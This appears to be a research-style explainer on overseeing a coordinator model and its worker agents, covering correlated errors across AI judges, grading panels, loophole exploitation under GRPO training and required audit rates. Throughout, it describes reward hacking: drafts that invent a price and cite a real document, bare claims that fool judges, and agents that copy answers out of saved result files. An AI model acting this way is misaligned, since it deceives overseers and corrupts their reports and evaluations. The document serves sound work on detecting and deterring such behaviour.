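The coordinator could grade each draft before using it, but that may not be enough. If another judge scores the finished report, a coordinator trained on that score can learn to approve the drafts it predicts will fool the judge. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with a prediction market, where traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward.

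Debate can also fail if the judge gains from accepting the solver's answer. The solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so they can't both gain from a deal, but that total doesn't include the judge's reward. If the judge is a coordinator that is rewarded for finishing, it and the solver both gain from acceptance, and only the critic loses. Kenton and colleagues used a frozen judge that had no use for the answers. Developers could keep a frozen copy of the coordinator to judge debates, provided it wasn't already too lenient when they froze it.

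Decoupled approval might suit a coordinator better. The worker could write two independent drafts, and the coordinator would use one and grade the other. Approving the graded draft wouldn't help finish the report, so the coordinator would have less reason to be lenient. This would double the drafting work, and the coordinator couldn't use the grade to decide whether the other draft was good enough for the council. It also wouldn't help when a bad draft fools a coordinator that is grading in good faith.

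A program's check gives the same result whether or not the coordinator needs the draft, as long as the coordinator can't skip or overrule the check. Peer prediction can also work if it compares a worker's report with those of other workers. If it uses the coordinator's opinion for the comparison instead, the worker earns its reward by predicting what the coordinator thinks, which recreates the yes-men problem.

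Optimising the workers' instructions would not change a lenient coordinator's incentives, but it might reveal them. If the instructions came to include "always cite a tender document, even if you found no price", a developer could see what the coordinator had been rewarding. The developer would have to find and remove that line, because a coordinator that benefits from easy approvals has little incentive to do so.

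## Does a second grader or an outside check solve the problem?

A developer could give the grading to a separate model instead of the coordinator, as Anthropic's managed agents do. A separate grader doesn't finish a report sooner by accepting the invented bus price, so it lacks the coordinator's reason to be lenient. But like an honest coordinator, it may still accept the price because a precise figure next to a real tender document looks right. A second grader therefore helps only if it makes different mistakes from the coordinator. The evidence on this comes from judges that, unlike coordinators, don't use the work they score.

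### How much two graders miss together

Suppose the coordinator misses 20% of bad drafts, a separate grader also misses 20%, and a draft enters the report only if both accept it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of bad work that both miss as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two false-positive rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the graders' errors. With both rates at 0.2, this comes to $0.04 + 0.16\rho$.

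| Correlation of errors | Bad drafts that both miss | Coordinator's misses that the second grader catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Accuracy can matter more than independence. Two graders that each miss 10% of bad drafts, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, together let through about 3.3% of bad drafts, compared with 4% for two fully independent graders that each miss 20%.

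With three graders, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how often all of them miss the same case. If each misses 20% and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, all three together could miss anything from 4% to 12%. At 12%, the third grader catches nothing that the other two both missed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 models in its pool failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while an estimate from their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Those models were answering questions rather than grading, and 17 is a small number, but the graders in a large panel may all miss the same cases more often than their pairwise correlations suggest.

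### How alike are models' mistakes?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. Their measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In its most extreme case, models from Google and Writer with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

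Similar models also grade each other generously. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after adjusting for accuracy, when marking answers without a reference. One large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

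More recent measurements provide values for the formula. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether fixed claims were true. After they adjusted for some models' tendency to answer yes, the errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.25. Two models both accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.3% if their errors had been independent. The models' individual error rates therefore account for most of the shared misses.

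This also explains why choosing a grader from another company helps so little. In a second test, Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the verdicts from the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared misses fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they rose slightly with another type of classifier. The rate of shared misses ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models coming from different companies.

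### Panels and peer rankings

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine well-known models from seven families. They judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

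$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. The panel scored 72.0% on the first dataset, against 71.8% for its best member. It did worse than its best member on two others, scoring 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. When all nine judges agreed on the first dataset, they were wrong 9% of the time. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

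Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings. Comparing panels with the best judge is also a little unfair, because a developer needs known answers to find out which judge is best. Without those answers, a developer who uses a panel at least avoids picking the worst judge.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied how a coordinator picks one draft from many. A small model attempted each of 120 mathematics problems 32 times, and judges chose the best attempt. Five judges together picked a right answer 10.0% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). A perfect judge would have picked one about 37% of the time. The panel was better at avoiding inflated scores than at finding right answers.

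The workers could also grade one another. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six older models ranked anonymous answers to the same questions, including their own. The best method of combining the rankings finds the order that contradicts them least. On one set of questions, its correlation with a ranking based on human votes averaged 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best single model. Another voting method gave −0.15, so the result depends heavily on the method.

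Models' rankings of themselves matched human preferences poorly, but Gao and colleagues found that the combined ranking stayed close to those preferences even with the self-rankings included. Excluding the self-rankings would remove only one vote in six. It also wouldn't stop related models from favouring each other, since three of the six were versions of GPT-4o, and a model's style can still be recognised when its name is hidden. The human votes measure which answers people like, and people might well like a draft that gives a precise but invented price.

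### Do panels hold up under training?

A panel that grades ordinary work fairly well may fail once a policy learns what it accepts. Zhou combined three of the judges from the self-training experiment, one each from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. Before training, this panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers. After the policy trained on the Qwen judge's verdicts alone, the panel accepted an average of 65% across three runs, and 55% in the run with the smallest increase.

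Correlation between the judges explains only part of this failure. In the mildest run, independent judges with the same individual acceptance rates would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers, not far below the actual 55%. The larger problem is that training made the answers more convincing to all three judges. Training directly against the panel didn't close the gap either, and it shifted the verdicts of a judge outside the panel even further.

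*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a similar failure with four evaluators, one of which was the policy itself. Averaging their scores made the reward smoother, but with longer training the reward still rose while accuracy fell. The policy had learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators rated highly.

Judges on a panel also wrongly reject some of the same answers. Yue and Vance rewarded their two policies by a majority vote of five strict judges, which rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. When the rejections were equally frequent but random, the losses were 19% and 50%.

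Making the judge independent of the answer it grades did work for Zhou. A judge that must commit to its own solution first accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, about 7% in this experiment. When Zhou used this judge's verdicts as the training reward, the false-positive rate stayed at zero. In the bus system, the grader would have to find the price before reading the draft, which means doing the worker's job a second time.

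### Can developers predict which weakness a policy will find?

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether it is possible to predict which of a judge's weaknesses training will exploit. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, GRPO and seven judges that had the reference answer. Like the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, most of these accepted some answers that contained no mathematics, such as a lone bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. The researchers tracked 14 such patterns.

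A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes tries the trick and the judge sometimes rewards it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of rewarded tries per training step a pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 here), $\hat p$ is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. To measure FPR, they showed the judge each pattern on 471 problems. To measure $\hat p$, they sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy. They recorded the resulting scores before training began. The table shows the two main candidates in one run.

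| Pattern | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that an advanced method confirmed the answer | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 |
| Claims that theorems prove the answer, without using any | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 |

The second pattern fools the judge more easily, but the first has the higher exposure. The researchers predicted that the first would take hold around step 82, with a 90% window from step 44 to step 153, and it took hold at step 60.

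Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained such a pattern, so Lyu and colleagues planted each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples used for an earlier round of training. Each pattern had a different share in each of the three starting policies. They counted a pattern as exploited if wrong answers that contained it and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points, as a share of all test answers, at two checks in a row. The 33 main runs with planted patterns gave 462 combinations of run and pattern. Exploitation occurred in 14 of these combinations, spread across 12 runs.

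| Score used for the prediction | Runs in which it picked the first exploited pattern | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the pattern | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The AUC column, based on 24 of the main runs, gives the chance that a score ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one. A judge's general accuracy predicted exploitation worse than guessing would, with an AUC of 0.379. In one comparison on hard problems, policies exploited a 97.9% accurate judge in all three runs and a 93.3% accurate judge in only one.

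Exposure also predicted when a pattern took hold. Doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold in the main runs. On easy problems, no pattern took hold even at an exposure of 9.4, which fits GRPO's tendency to reinforce accepted cheats most strongly on hard problems.

Ten further runs tested the method under harder conditions. In six, the researchers planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler scores, and exposure made the correct prediction every time. In the other four, a fixed rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three of these runs, and the judge's acceptance rate did so in none. Where the rule blocked the original winner, another pattern took over after a delay of only 10 or 20 steps.

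The method failed in three ways. It predicts the first exploited pattern but not later ones, and in six runs a second pattern took hold, each time one that the judge accepted more often. In the fourth run with a blocked pattern, the judge accepted the predicted trick 30% of the time but already accepted 26% of all answers, so the trick gave almost no advantage. In one run with a judge the researchers had set aside for testing, a pattern with an exposure of 2.7 never took hold.

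Applying this to a coordinator would be harder. The policy was small, the tricks were planted, and the researchers knew all 14 in advance. The wrong answers that fooled the judges in Haosen Wang's experiments looked like ordinary schoolwork, and no one would have listed them in advance. To calculate the exposure of "invent a price and cite a real document", a developer would need drafts known to contain invented prices, and finding those requires checking some drafts by other means.

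### How often must someone check?

Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge gives a draft 0.9, the draft may be excellent, or every judge may be overrating it by the same amount.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake, even if we don't know which statement is true. On three of their datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

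For the rest, someone has to compare a sample of the work with the truth. Suppose a cheat earns 1 if nobody audits it and $-F$ if an audit catches it, while honest work earns $q$ on average. At an audit rate $a$, cheating stops paying when

$$(1-a) - aF < q, \qquad\text{or}\qquad a > \frac{1-q}{1+F}.$$

With $q = 0.6$, the developers must audit more than 20% of drafts if $F$ is 1, and more than 10% if $F$ is 3. On a hard subtask where honest work earns only 0.2, both minimum rates double.

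Imperfect audits raise the rate. Let an audit catch a cheat with probability $d$ and wrongly punish good honest work with probability $e$, and let honest work earn 1 when the grader accepts it, which happens with probability $q$. The condition becomes

$$a > \frac{1-q}{(1+F)(d-eq)}.$$

| Quality of the audit | Rate needed, $F = 1$ | Rate needed, $F = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every cheat | 20% | 10% |
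| Catches 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly punishes 10% of good work | 27% | 13.5% |
| Catches 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Catches 20% | 100% | 50% |

Larger penalties may help less under GRPO than the table suggests, because a heavy penalty widens the spread of grades that GRPO divides by. Suppose one attempt in a group of four cheats, each of the other three has a 60% chance of acceptance, and audits are perfect. If $F$ is 1, the cheating attempt's average advantage turns negative only above an audit rate of about 30%, and tripling $F$ lowers that threshold only to about 28%. Training that subtracts the group's average without dividing by the spread, as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* does, follows the simpler formula.

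These figures suggest that 1% of known answers should have been far too few, yet it largely prevented the collapse in that study. One likely reason is that the policy was already solving more than 90% of the problems when it began to cheat. At $q = 0.95$ and $F = 3$, the formula requires only 1.25%. The reward was also the logarithm of the evaluator's confidence, so the penalty for a firm rejection could be much larger than 3. Neither condition would hold for a worker that usually fails its subtask and receives a simple accept or reject.

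### Who checks, and against what?

Audits against hidden answers work only if the answers stay hidden. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found saved result files and copied the expected answers out of them. They scored 100% on six sets of tests on which clean runs scored between 35% and 89%. The audit sample also has to exclude examples used to adjust the judge. In the same project, developers adjusted a judge until it matched human labels on 80% of a small sample, but it matched them on only 52% of the full set.

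Using models as auditors brings back the problem of shared errors. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures whether agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. A person labelled a small number of runs, mostly difficult ones. The two judges agreed on 23 of these, but their shared verdict matched the person's label on only 18 of the 23.

People make mistakes too, even on short factual answers. Yue and Vance used a strong model with the reference answers as their auditor and had three people check each of 200 verdicts. The people reached a decision on 189 and agreed with the model on 93% of those. But they confirmed only 85% of the answers that the model counted as right and a trained policy had refused to give.

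Developers can audit fewer drafts by choosing the ones most likely to be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal states to find false claims that two models had both accepted. Among the 10% of claims it ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector worked much worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. A policy could also learn to write drafts that the detector doesn't flag, so some audits should remain random.

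The time an audit takes depends on the task. Checking the price of a bus takes a few minutes with the tender document. Checking the report on cities that have already switched takes much longer, because an auditor has to repeat the search to discover that the worker left out a city where the buses failed. Nobody can check the final recommendation until the council has run the buses for several winters. Auditing only the prices would be quick, but it would leave the other two workers as free to cheat as before.
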